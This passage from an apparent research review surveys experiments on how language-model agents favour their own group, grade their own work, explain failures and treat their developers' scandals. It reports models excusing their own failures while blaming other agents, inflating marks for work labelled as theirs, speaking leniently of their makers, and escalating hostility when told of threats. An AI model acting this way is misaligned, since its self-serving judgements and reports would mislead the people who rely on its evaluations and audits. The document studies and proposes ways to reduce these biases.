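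The other family was always GPT, and none of the tested models belonged to it. The models may therefore have discounted GPT because it was another family, or because they had picked up a poor opinion of GPT in particular. To separate these explanations, researchers would also need to show GPT models a majority from another family. Taylor and Jaggi's study had a similar weakness, because it had no Muslim participants. However, the models discounted Group Green even more than GPT, and swapping the colours made almost no difference, so a bad reputation isn't necessary for the effect.

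Every majority in this experiment was wrong, so distrusting outsiders improved the models' answers. Distrust can also do harm, as Soffer and colleagues found when they added one participant who gave the right answer. Averaged over the three kinds of group, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time, but 21.4% of the time when a member of the other group contradicted that majority with the right answer. In a system with models from several developers, a correct objection from one developer's model might therefore make another developer's models more likely to follow a wrong majority of their own.

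Letting the models reason before answering removed most of these differences. Conformity to an unlabelled majority fell to 6.7%. Averaged over the three kinds of group, conformity was 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other. Neither rate differed significantly from 6.7%, though the arbitrary colours still had a small effect. However, the agents in Del Giudice and colleagues' games also reasoned before they voted, sometimes at great length, and still split into factions. Group labels may be easier to ignore when working out the answer to a question than when deciding whom to vote for.

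These effects are also smaller in the models than in people. Soffer and colleagues based their experiment on one from 1990, in which people conformed to a wrong answer 32% of the time when there were no groups, 58% when the answer came from their own group and 8% when it came from another group. The models resembled people more in discounting answers from another group than in following their own group.

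### Humans as the other group

The table also shows that models did not significantly discount a human majority, even though they followed an AI majority more than an unlabelled one. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, found a similar exception when agents shared out points. They divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups, and each agent repeatedly chose one of 13 ways to split points between two recipients, where giving more to one always meant giving less to the other. The agents favoured recipients from their own group when both groups consisted of agents, but this bias disappeared when the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human.

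Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may make an exception for people because developers train them to defer to human input. They also point out that models may assume unlabelled participants are human, in which case a human majority would get the same treatment as an unlabelled one. Under either explanation, models seem more likely to treat another AI agent as an outsider than they are to treat a person that way. The exception does not depend on which company built the other agent, so it provides no direct evidence about how models treat other developers' agents.

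### When favouring one's own group has a price

The allocators in Wang and colleagues' study could not have kept the points they gave away. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) says that this matters a great deal. Chen split eight agents at a time into two arbitrarily named groups, had them divide points for ten rounds and then tested each agent's choices separately. The experiments covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models from Anthropic.

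In one version of the experiment, an agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could keep none for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the agent's own side minus the points given to the other. With no shared history, the group label alone produced a difference of 6.23 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 9.57 for GPT-5.6 Terra. These differences fell to 1.84 and 2.25 when agents could keep points for themselves. Across the twelve OpenAI models with a substantial label effect, the median fell from about 6 points to about 2.

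Part of the original effect came from the wording. When Chen deleted a sentence telling agents that they would "receive nothing either way", the share of all-or-nothing splits by GPT-4.1 Mini fell from more than half to a quarter. Chen's explanation is that a model tends to act out its group membership when it loses nothing by doing so, and largely stops when it has something to lose.

When agents had to give up something to award points, their choices depended more on what they had seen other agents do than on the label. After ten rounds, favouritism rose by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and it extended to strangers with the same label. To find out why, Chen replaced the real history with invented ones. In one, each group favoured itself, and in another, the agent's own group favoured the other side. In a third, groups favoured themselves, but the outsider asking for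 points had always been generous to the agent, while the insider had been stingy.

The table gives the results for five models when giving points had a cost. Positive numbers mean that the agent favoured its own group.

| Model | Change after live play | Each group favoured itself | Own group favoured the other | Generous outsider, stingy insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.77 | 5.97 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
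| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.75 | 8.96 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.07 | 5.61 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.08 | 5.74 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.07 | 0.83 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All the models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so, which loyalty to a group label can't explain. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe. The more capable models also put generosity above group membership, siding with a generous outsider over a stingy insider. The four smallest OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, sided with their own group.

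GPT-6 Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 split points almost evenly in live play, but the invented histories suggest that Astra and Sonnet can still show group bias. In their live games, both began by splitting evenly, saw everyone else do the same, and carried on. After an invented history in which groups favoured themselves, they favoured their own group by more than 5 points. Of the three, only Opus mostly did not copy that behaviour, though it did copy generosity towards the other group. An even split among copies of one model is therefore a poor guide to how that model would act among partners that favour their own group.

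Chen's groups had invented names, and the agents had no indication that the other group came from another developer. The results still help explain why labels had such strong effects in other experiments. In Soffer and colleagues' questions, following its own group had no visible downside for the model. In Del Giudice and colleagues' games, an agent gave up no points by voting with its own label, although the whole group could lose. Those games also lasted many rounds, so agents may have copied label-based voting once a few had started it. Comparing first-round votes with later ones would help separate the effect of the label from that of imitation.

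The results also depend on how the task is worded. In Chen's experiments, rewriting the instructions in plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 Mini. Only nine of the stronger models showed a substantial effect under all four wordings Chen tried.

### From favouritism to hostility

Withholding points from outsiders is much milder than attacking them. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, studied hostility in a simulated town of 25 agents, each playing its own human character, divided into two arbitrary groups. They repeatedly inserted beliefs into the agents' context, telling some that the other group threatened their safety and resources, others that it threatened their values and traditions, and others that it did both or neither.

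Over three simulated days, threats to safety and resources increased hostile acts more than threats to values did. Threats to values made a difference only when the agents did not also perceive a physical threat. Friendly contact between the groups arose without prompting, and hostility fell in the hours afterward. If agents from different developers behaved the same way, a dispute over limited computing time might be more dangerous than a difference in style or principles.

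That comparison calls for caution because the agents were playing townspeople, and the researchers had inserted beliefs such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B". A model that turns hostile after reading this may be continuing the story the researchers began. The simulation shows that agents can escalate when they believe another group is a threat, but not that they would form such a belief about another developer's models.

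Chen came closer to testing how agents respond to mistreatment. In one set of invented histories, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. These histories had no general effect on favouritism. GPT-4o favoured its own group by 2.4 points more afterwards, while GPT-5.1 did so by 2.0 points less. The pattern Pettigrew expected from a history of conflict between groups therefore doesn't appear reliably, at least in how these models share points.

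### Differences that are real

An AI agent may be right to expect different behaviour from different developers' models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where two players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to defect, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 71.5% of the time. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did.

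Comparing Opus 4.6 with GPT-5 Nano is not quite fair. Opus 4.6 and eight other frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and opponent. GPT-5 Nano and 15 other models, most of them cheaper, also played one another. But even among those 16, cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 56.8%, so some of the difference must come from the models themselves.

A model's family is nevertheless a poor guide to how much it cooperates. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models, from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's and from 39.3% to 71.5% among Anthropic's. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. An agent that had learned to trust OpenAI's older small models and distrust Google's would have been wrong about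 both a few versions later. All 25 models predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so these figures may already not reflect current systems.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly a partner's behaviour can outweigh its label. Suppose an agent knows only that its partner is an OpenAI model, and thinks that it is equally likely to be GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 Nano. According to Affonso, GPT-4.1 cooperated 72.2% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and GPT-5 Nano did so 2.1% of the time. If the agent cooperates and its partner cooperates in the next round, the odds that the partner is GPT-4.1 become:

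1 × 0.722/0.021 = 34, which is a probability of 97%

If the partner defects instead, the odds that it is GPT-5 Nano become 0.979/0.278, or 3.5, a probability of 78%. A single move can thus tell an agent a good deal about its partner that it couldn't learn from the developer's name. The more capable models in Chen's study used this kind of evidence when they preferred a generous outsider to a stingy insider.

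Real differences in how much models cooperate can't justify all the behavior in the other experiments. A model's willingness to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is no evidence of whether it answered a science question correctly. And no difference between models could justify distrusting Group Green, or treating a Qwen model as a Gemma because someone shuffled the labels.

### Hiding the labels

If labels cause the trouble, operators can remove them. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend telling agents only what they need to know about one another's abilities. The program that assigns the work can still record which developer's model did what, so engineers can trace mistakes.

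Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, provide separate evidence that hiding identities reduces favoritism. They gave agents human characters and showed each agent two wrong answers, one from a peer with a similar character and one from a peer with a different character. Agents adopted the similar peer's answer more often. When Lei and colleagues removed the character descriptions but kept the answers, the difference nearly vanished. They also tried three kinds of instruction that left the descriptions in place, and the most effective was to tell agents to judge arguments on their logical merit. The experiment grouped agents by human character rather than by developer.

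Hiding labels is less effective once agents have a history together. In Chen's experiments, agents that could no longer see group labels still favoured their own side because they remembered which individuals had belonged to it. When Chen also gave the individuals new names, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. But new names also erase each agent's record, so a reliable partner from another developer would have to earn trust again.

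Agents might eventually recognise other models by their style too. Affonso compared the wording of the models' reasoning and found that Anthropic's models closely resembled one another, while each of OpenAI's models was closer to another developer's average than to OpenAI's. An agent might therefore learn to recognise an unlabelled Claude model more easily than an unlabelled GPT model. However, none of the groups that Del Giudice and colleagues left unlabelled divided in this way, and none included a Claude model.

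## How language models explain the conduct of other agents

In Del Giudice and colleagues' games, an agent could vote with others who shared its label without any view about why the rest voted as they did. To find out whether language models show the ultimate attribution error, researchers have to ask the models why another agent did something good or bad, and check whether the answer changes with that agent's group.

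Nobody appears to have studied this with agents from different developers. Researchers have studied parts of the problem separately, including how models explain failures, what motives they attribute to people, how they grade a rival's work, and how they discuss their makers' scandals.

### One failure, two roles

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, asked whether a model explains the same failure differently when the failure is its own. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed tasks, in areas such as coding, translation and customer service, and told it to leave the cause unclear. In half of the records an agent worked for a person, and in the other half one agent carried out another's plan.

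Each model read every record twice. One set of instructions made it the actor, reflecting on its own work, and the other made it an observer, auditing the work from outside. Nothing else changed. The model had to choose between an internal cause, such as a gap in the agent's logic, and an external one, such as vague instructions. For the records with two agents, the results were:

| Model | Circumstances as actor, the agent as observer | The reverse | The agent both times | Circumstances both times |
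|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 3% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 10% | 33% | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23% | 5% | 32% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 8% | 31% | 30% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 3% | 32% | 36% |
| QwQ-32B | 25% | 4% | 28% | 43% |

All six models switched much more often in the direction that excused the actor, whereas a model answering at random would switch equally often in both directions. On average, they blamed the agent in 39% of cases when they were the actor and 59% when they were the observer.

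The models excused themselves less when the other party was a person. They blamed the agent in both roles in 51% to 94% of those records. GPT-5.1 had the highest rate and hardly ever blamed the person's instructions. Soffer and colleagues found a similar exception for people when models followed a majority.

Li and colleagues describe the actor-observer asymmetry as well established in humans, but in Malle's meta-analysis it held only for negative events. Li and colleagues tested only failures, so the models' results match the human pattern for negative events. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would reverse the pattern for successes, as people did in the meta-analysis.

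The gap affects what we can conclude about groups from the results. If we treat the model itself as an in-group of one, the experiment fills two of Pettigrew's four cells, with a rate of 0.59 for out-group harm and 0.39 for in-group harm. The first half of the interaction contrast is then 0.20. The whole contrast would also be 0.20 if the models explained successes by character equally often in both roles. It would be zero if they attributed their own successes to circumstances 20 percentage points more often than other agents' successes, and the models would then simply tend to explain their own conduct by circumstances. The instructions also didn't specify who had developed the other agent, so a model may treat every agent but itself this way, including copies of itself.

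The records had no right answer, so neither explanation was a mistake. Li and colleagues also ran a test with known causes, using a system in which one stage fetched evidence and a second stage used it to answer a question. A wrong answer counted as an external failure for the second stage if the first had missed necessary evidence, and as an internal failure if the evidence was complete. Three models assessed these cases from both sides, and in 10% to 25% of cases they blamed circumstances when taking the actor's side and the agent when taking the observer's. However, the instructions cast the actor as defensive and the observer as critical, which encouraged some of this difference.

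They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reduce it. The model learned to state its first reaction, argue the opposite case and then reconcile the two against the evidence. This cut the rate of self-excusing switches from 22.7% to 5.4% on financial questions and from 22.2% to 10.2% on database questions. The trained model also identified the true cause more often, at 71% against 50% and 61% against 35% respectively. In people, Beal and colleagues found that supplying a favourable explanation for an out-group member's act did not help. Making the perceiver argue for that explanation may work better, at least in a model that developers can retrain.

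### Explaining what people do

Language models can take into account the factors that blame depends on. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked 32 models who was responsible or to blame in short stories. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The platoon leader and the soldier under him know that there are workers in one building, but the general doesn't. The platoon leader chooses the building with the workers. The models' answers partly agreed with those of two psychology experts, and larger models agreed more. Yu and colleagues could also detect some of the factors relevant to blame, including intention and control, in the models' internal activity.

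A model can understand intention and still apply different standards to different groups. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, looked for this in three models, using 140,000 prompts about people who succeed or fail. Names signalled each person's gender, race, religion or nationality. The model chose among effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck, and the researchers calculated a score from the probability it gave each answer:

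Score = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck)

If a model explains a woman's win in a competition with probabilities of 0.3 for effort, 0.2 for ability, 0.2 for difficulty and 0.3 for luck, the score is zero. If the probabilities for a man's win are 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.6, so the model gives him more credit for the same result.

Raj and colleagues found differences along all four dimensions, the largest between men and women. They conclude that models give marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure, but some of their detailed results don't fit this pattern so neatly. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men from the same groups, while White and Black men both received mostly external explanations. The models often attributed the failures of Russians, French people, Germans, Japanese and Koreans to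 internal causes, which doesn't follow any obvious order of privilege. All three models also tended to explain a man's failure more internally when another man failed at the same task than when he failed alone.

A language model isn't a woman, a Korean or a Muslim, so loyalty to its own group can't explain these differences. It probably learned them as stereotypes from human writing. In the arithmetic for Sagar and Schofield's experiment, the differences belong to *s* (stereotype) rather than *g* (group membership). An agent could pick up a stereotype of another developer's models in the same way, from news articles and online reviews, and apply it without favouring its own developer.

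### Does a model see malice?

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, studied motives directly. They used a story from earlier research about an insurance employee named Stephan, who learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. Depending on the version, he keeps quiet or reports it to the company, the regulator or a newspaper. In the original study, 201 people wrote down why they thought he acted as he did. Wu and Shi had Gemma 4 12B, an open model, complete a sentence about what Stephan wanted, 100 times for each version. A second model then sorted all the answers without labels showing which came from people.

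| Who answered, and what they read | Answers that mention harming, embarrassing or getting back at colleagues |
|---|---|
| People, original story | 8.5% to 16.3% |
| Gemma, original story | 0% to 1% |
| Gemma, with an added sentence about Stephan moving an armchair | 0% to 7% |
| Gemma, with an added sentence giving Stephan a grudge | 55% to 93% |

Part of the gap between people and Gemma may come from the format. People wrote freely and often gave several motives, while the researchers counted only the first sentence of each of Gemma's completions, which left Gemma less room to mention revenge as an afterthought. But the gap also appeared in ratings, where people and models answered the same questions about a similar story. In it, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. When the doctor reported the false billing, Gemma, four Claude models and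 five older models all gave lower ratings than people did to the idea that he wanted to harm or humiliate someone.

A model might register malice internally but have learned not to mention it. To check, Wu and Shi trained linear probes, which are simple statistical tests that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it registers a motive. The probe readings for malice were about as low as Gemma's ratings, but Gemma's ratings for duty and concern for others were well above the readings. Gemma therefore seems to overstate virtue, but the probes gave no sign that it hides suspicion. However, a probe can miss whatever it wasn't built to detect, and running one on the Claude models requires access to their internals.

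These results count against the idea that language models have a general hostile bias. Reporting fraud is a decent act that hurts somebody, so a suspicious observer can easily explain it away as revenge, but Gemma almost never did so without being given a reason. When the doctor kept quiet, it attributed his silence to duty and concern less than people did. Even so, a model with a general hostile bias should have attributed ill will to Stephan.

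However, Stephan is a human in a story that mentions no opposing groups, and developers may have trained their models to speak well of people. The experiment therefore can't show how Gemma would explain the same conduct by a GPT agent.

Shared records could have the same effect as the grudge sentence. An agent working in a shared system may read logs of earlier disputes, such as one in which its developer's agents took computing time that another developer's agents needed. It might then interpret an unexplained delay the next week as revenge. In Chen's experiments, invented histories of mistreatment had no general effect on how agents divided points, but Chen didn't ask the agents to explain anything, and an agent might share evenly with a group whose motives it distrusts.

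Inferring malice from a delay can also be reasonable after a real dispute. A grudge makes revenge more likely, so by Bayes' rule suspicion should rise somewhat. It would be a mistake to raise it more for another developer's agents than for one's own when their records are equally bad, or to count a log entry as evidence when it only repeats an earlier agent's guess. Wu and Shi's story had one actor and one true grudge, so it doesn't test for either mistake.

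### Marking a rival's work

Many companies use language models to grade the work of other models, so there is more research on how models grade other agents' work than on how they explain other agents' conduct. Grades can show whether a model judges the same work differently when it thinks a rival produced it, but they don't include an explanation of why the work turned out well or badly.

Comparing a model's marks for its own work with its marks for other work isn't enough, because its own work may be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by having people mark the work too. Their model of a judge's score amounts to:

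Judge's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + bonus for own work + bonus for its family's work

In one illustration, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.25 for its own work. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40. Among nine models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a bonus to their own work and also favoured models of the same family. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own work, and Llama 3 8B marked its own work down. All nine models are now old. The family bonus may also come from similar training rather than loyalty, since models trained alike may score the same qualities highly, including some that the human markers overlooked.

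In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences. All ten models then judged the sets on a seven-point scale.

Without labels, judges gave their own work an average bonus of 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges. This estimate leaves out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. Including them raised it to 0.18, but an analysis that kept all ten judges and let the bonus vary between them again found no significant self-preference. Some judges seemed to favour themselves before these adjustments. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 1.09 points more than other models' sets, but nearly every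 other judge rated Kimi's sets highly too. Grok 4.3 and one of the two Qwen models rated their own sets lower than the rest.

Chae and colleagues found that labels changed the marks that judges gave. They paired sets that a judge had rated almost equally, then told it, sometimes falsely, that a set was either its own or another language model's. The average mark was about 4.9 for sets labelled "own" and 4.5 for sets labelled "other", regardless of who had chosen them. All ten judges favoured the sets labelled as their own. The models therefore responded to what they were told about authorship rather than to actual authorship, much as the factions in Del Giudice and colleagues' games followed false family names. Because "another language model" could be a closely related one from the same developer, the experiment shows that models favour themselves but doesn't establish that they favour their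 family.

Real names can have the opposite effect. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had three models write blog posts on ten topics and choose the best post on each. The table shows how often each model chose its own post.

| Judge | No labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 45% |
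| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 60% |

Gemini mostly stopped choosing its own posts when they were labelled with its name. When the researchers labelled the same posts "Claude", Gemini chose them 51% of the time. Claude chose its own posts only 18% of the time when they were labelled "Gemini". Gemini's choices contradict Saraf and colleagues' claim that judges favoured whatever they believed to be their own. The models behaved more as though they all knew Claude had a good reputation and Gemini a bad one.

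If Saraf and colleagues had tested only Claude, they would have found that it promotes itself and disparages a rival, and they could have mistaken a shared reputation for loyalty. Studies of people that test only one group risk the same mistake. The percentages are rough because the study covered only ten topics and three models, and reputations change as developers release new versions. But any experiment with real model names still measures reputation along with group membership.

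### Scandals at the company that made the model

A model's developer is a company rather than another agent, but if models are loyal to anyone, it might be to their developers. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had other models score how favourable each response was. They preregistered their main analysis.

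Finke and Casper's statistical model accounts for differences in how bad companies' scandals are and in how lenient language models are overall. It does this in roughly the same way as the interaction contrast. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1, a company's own models score 0.50 for stories about that company and 0.40 for other stories, while other companies' models score 0.45 and 0.40, respectively. The partiality is then (0.50 − 0.40) − (0.45 − 0.40), or 0.05.

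| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Models from four of the seven companies were more lenient towards their own makers. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google were not, and their intervals are narrow enough to rule out an effect as large as Anthropic's. Finke and Casper also checked whether models graded responses more generously when the story concerned their own maker, and found no such bias. At each of the four companies whose models favoured their maker, the newest model did so least. Companies may be correcting the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

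Some of the responses do contain explanations. In one story, xAI's Grok had looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering a political question. Grok 4.3 called this "a transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had already fixed. This explanation makes the fault temporary, as the Italian racing teams did when they described a teammate's bad behaviour in concrete terms. But Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable, and they scored how kind the responses were, not what type of cause they gave. Every story was negative, so nobody knows whether the same models would explain away a rival company's good deeds.

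The researchers can't say why the partiality exists. A company may have trained its model to have it, either deliberately or by accident through documents its staff wrote. A model might also have developed the tendency without any such training, and only this would resemble a group loyalty that the model formed for itself. Another reason for caution is that, in at least 23 responses, two Claude models treated reports of events after their training had ended as a possible test. A model has some reason to doubt a scandal missing from its training data, though it should doubt reports about its competitors equally.

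### When position looks like loyalty

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, came close to reporting a group bias that wasn't there. The experiment simulated a six-step supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. An agent handled each step and filed a report, and Arslan introduced a defect at one of the first five steps. The six steps belonged to one, three or six companies, depending on the version. Company membership was only an assigned identity, since every agent in a given chain was a copy of the same model.

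Agents that reported a problem could say where they thought it had started. They were much worse at this when the defect came from their own company:

| Model and number of companies | Correct when own company was at fault | Correct when another company was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, three companies | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, six companies | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, three companies | 42.5% | 59.6% |
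| Claude Haiku 4.5, six companies | 18.5% | 63.8% |

An agent at the faulty step finds the defect in the material in front of it and naturally assumes that it came from upstream, which can look as if the agent is covering for its own side. Suppose that the agent at step four always blames step three. It is right a third of the time when the fault lies equally often at steps one, two and three, and never when the fault is its own. This rule produces the same pattern as loyalty would, even though it takes no account of companies.

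Arslan tested this with the version in which one company owned all six steps, so no agent had another company to blame. Accuracy still varied widely with position, from 5.4% to 97.7% among agents one step after the defect. It was similar at the same positions in chains with one company and with three (97.7% and 97.6% in one case, 16.4% and 17.3% in another), and Arslan rejected the hypothesis of self-exculpation.

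The same confusion could easily arise in a real system. If one developer's agents usually write code and another's usually review it, the reviewers will constantly see the writers' mistakes but rarely their own. Li and colleagues' results suggest that these roles alone would lead the two groups to disagree about whose fault a failure was. An engineer who sorted the complaints by developer would see what looked like hostility between the groups, and could test whether the roles explained it by having the agents swap jobs.

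A mistaken accusation can also spread. Arslan had another model read the agents' reports and decide where any defect had started. Across 7,996 episodes with no defect and no complaint, this auditor never accused anyone. When an agent raised a false alarm in a chain with no defect, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34% of cases for GPT-4.1 Mini's chains and 63% for Claude Haiku 4.5's. In GPT-4.1 Mini's chains that did contain a defect but where no agent had named the true source, the auditor found it only 4% of the time. Deleting the one clause in which agents stated their suspicions raised this to 45%, but it also made the auditor 15 points less accurate when the agents had been right. So if a few agents became biased against another developer's models, an auditor that didn't share the bias might still turn their suspicions into an official finding.

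### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied both an AI agent's lineage and whether it did something harmful or kind, then recorded how other agents explained its behavior. The studies above contain most of what such an experiment would need.

In one possible test, agents from several developers share limited computing time. In the harmful episodes, one agent takes time that another had reserved. In the kind ones, it gives up some of its own. Both acts should involve the same amount of time, so that neither is more important than the other. In half the episodes the system's scheduler forces the transfer, and in the other half the agent chooses it freely. The researchers then know the true cause, as Li and colleagues did in their second test, and can tell an error from a difference of opinion.

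An agent who wasn't involved reads the record and explains the act. Each record should appear with the actor's true family name, with a shuffled one, with an arbitrary name such as Team Blue, and with none. The unlabelled records provide the baseline that most human studies lack, and the different labels separate several explanations for a positive interaction contrast:

| What drives the explanations | What the results should show |
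|---|---|
| The family name | The bias follows the labels, even when they are false |
| Style or shared training | The bias follows the true families, even with false labels or none |
| Any group boundary | Team Blue and Team Gold produce a bias as well |
| Reputation | Every family favours the same developers, including families that rank themselves low |
| Position in the system | The bias disappears when agents swap jobs |

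For the reputation row, each model family must serve as both judge and actor, so that no family is always the out-group, as GPT was in the study by Soffer and colleagues. To separate lineage from family name, the experiment would also need a model that another company has retrained and renamed. A Qwen model could then read about a Qwen derivative with an unfamiliar name and an unrelated model labelled "Qwen".

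The agent should first explain the act in its own words, because a forced choice between internal and external causes would repeat the problems in the human studies. Researchers could then ask it whether the actor had a choice, meant to cause harm and would do the same again, and whether other models from the same developer would too. The question about harm measures hostile attribution. The last question shows whether the agent treats a kind act as an exception, since an explanation that does so would otherwise look like praise.

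The experiment would have to be large. If each of the four cells contains *n* independent episodes, the standard error of the interaction contrast is at most 1/√*n*. With 100 episodes per cell, the measured contrast could be off by about 0.2, which is more than the 0.14 that Hunter and Stringer found among Catholic boys. With 800 per cell, the margin falls to about 0.07. The episodes need to differ from one another, because asking a model about the same record 800 times mostly shows how it responds to that record.

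Finally, after reading the record, the agent should act, for example by deciding whether to lend the actor computing time. Lending should leave the agent worse off, because Chen found that much of the favouritism between groups shrank once agents had something to lose. Half of the agents should act before they explain, in case giving an explanation changes what they do.

A further version of the experiment could test whether explaining harm by a group's character leads to retaliation, which research on human conflict has left open. Researchers can give copies of one model the same record of a harmful act, with a randomly assigned explanation. If the copies told that the actor is greedy lend less than the copies told that the scheduler forced the act, the explanation caused the difference. Because the agents would be given their explanations, as the townspeople were in Abdurahman and colleagues'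 simulation, researchers would still need the main experiment to find out whether agents reach such explanations unprompted.
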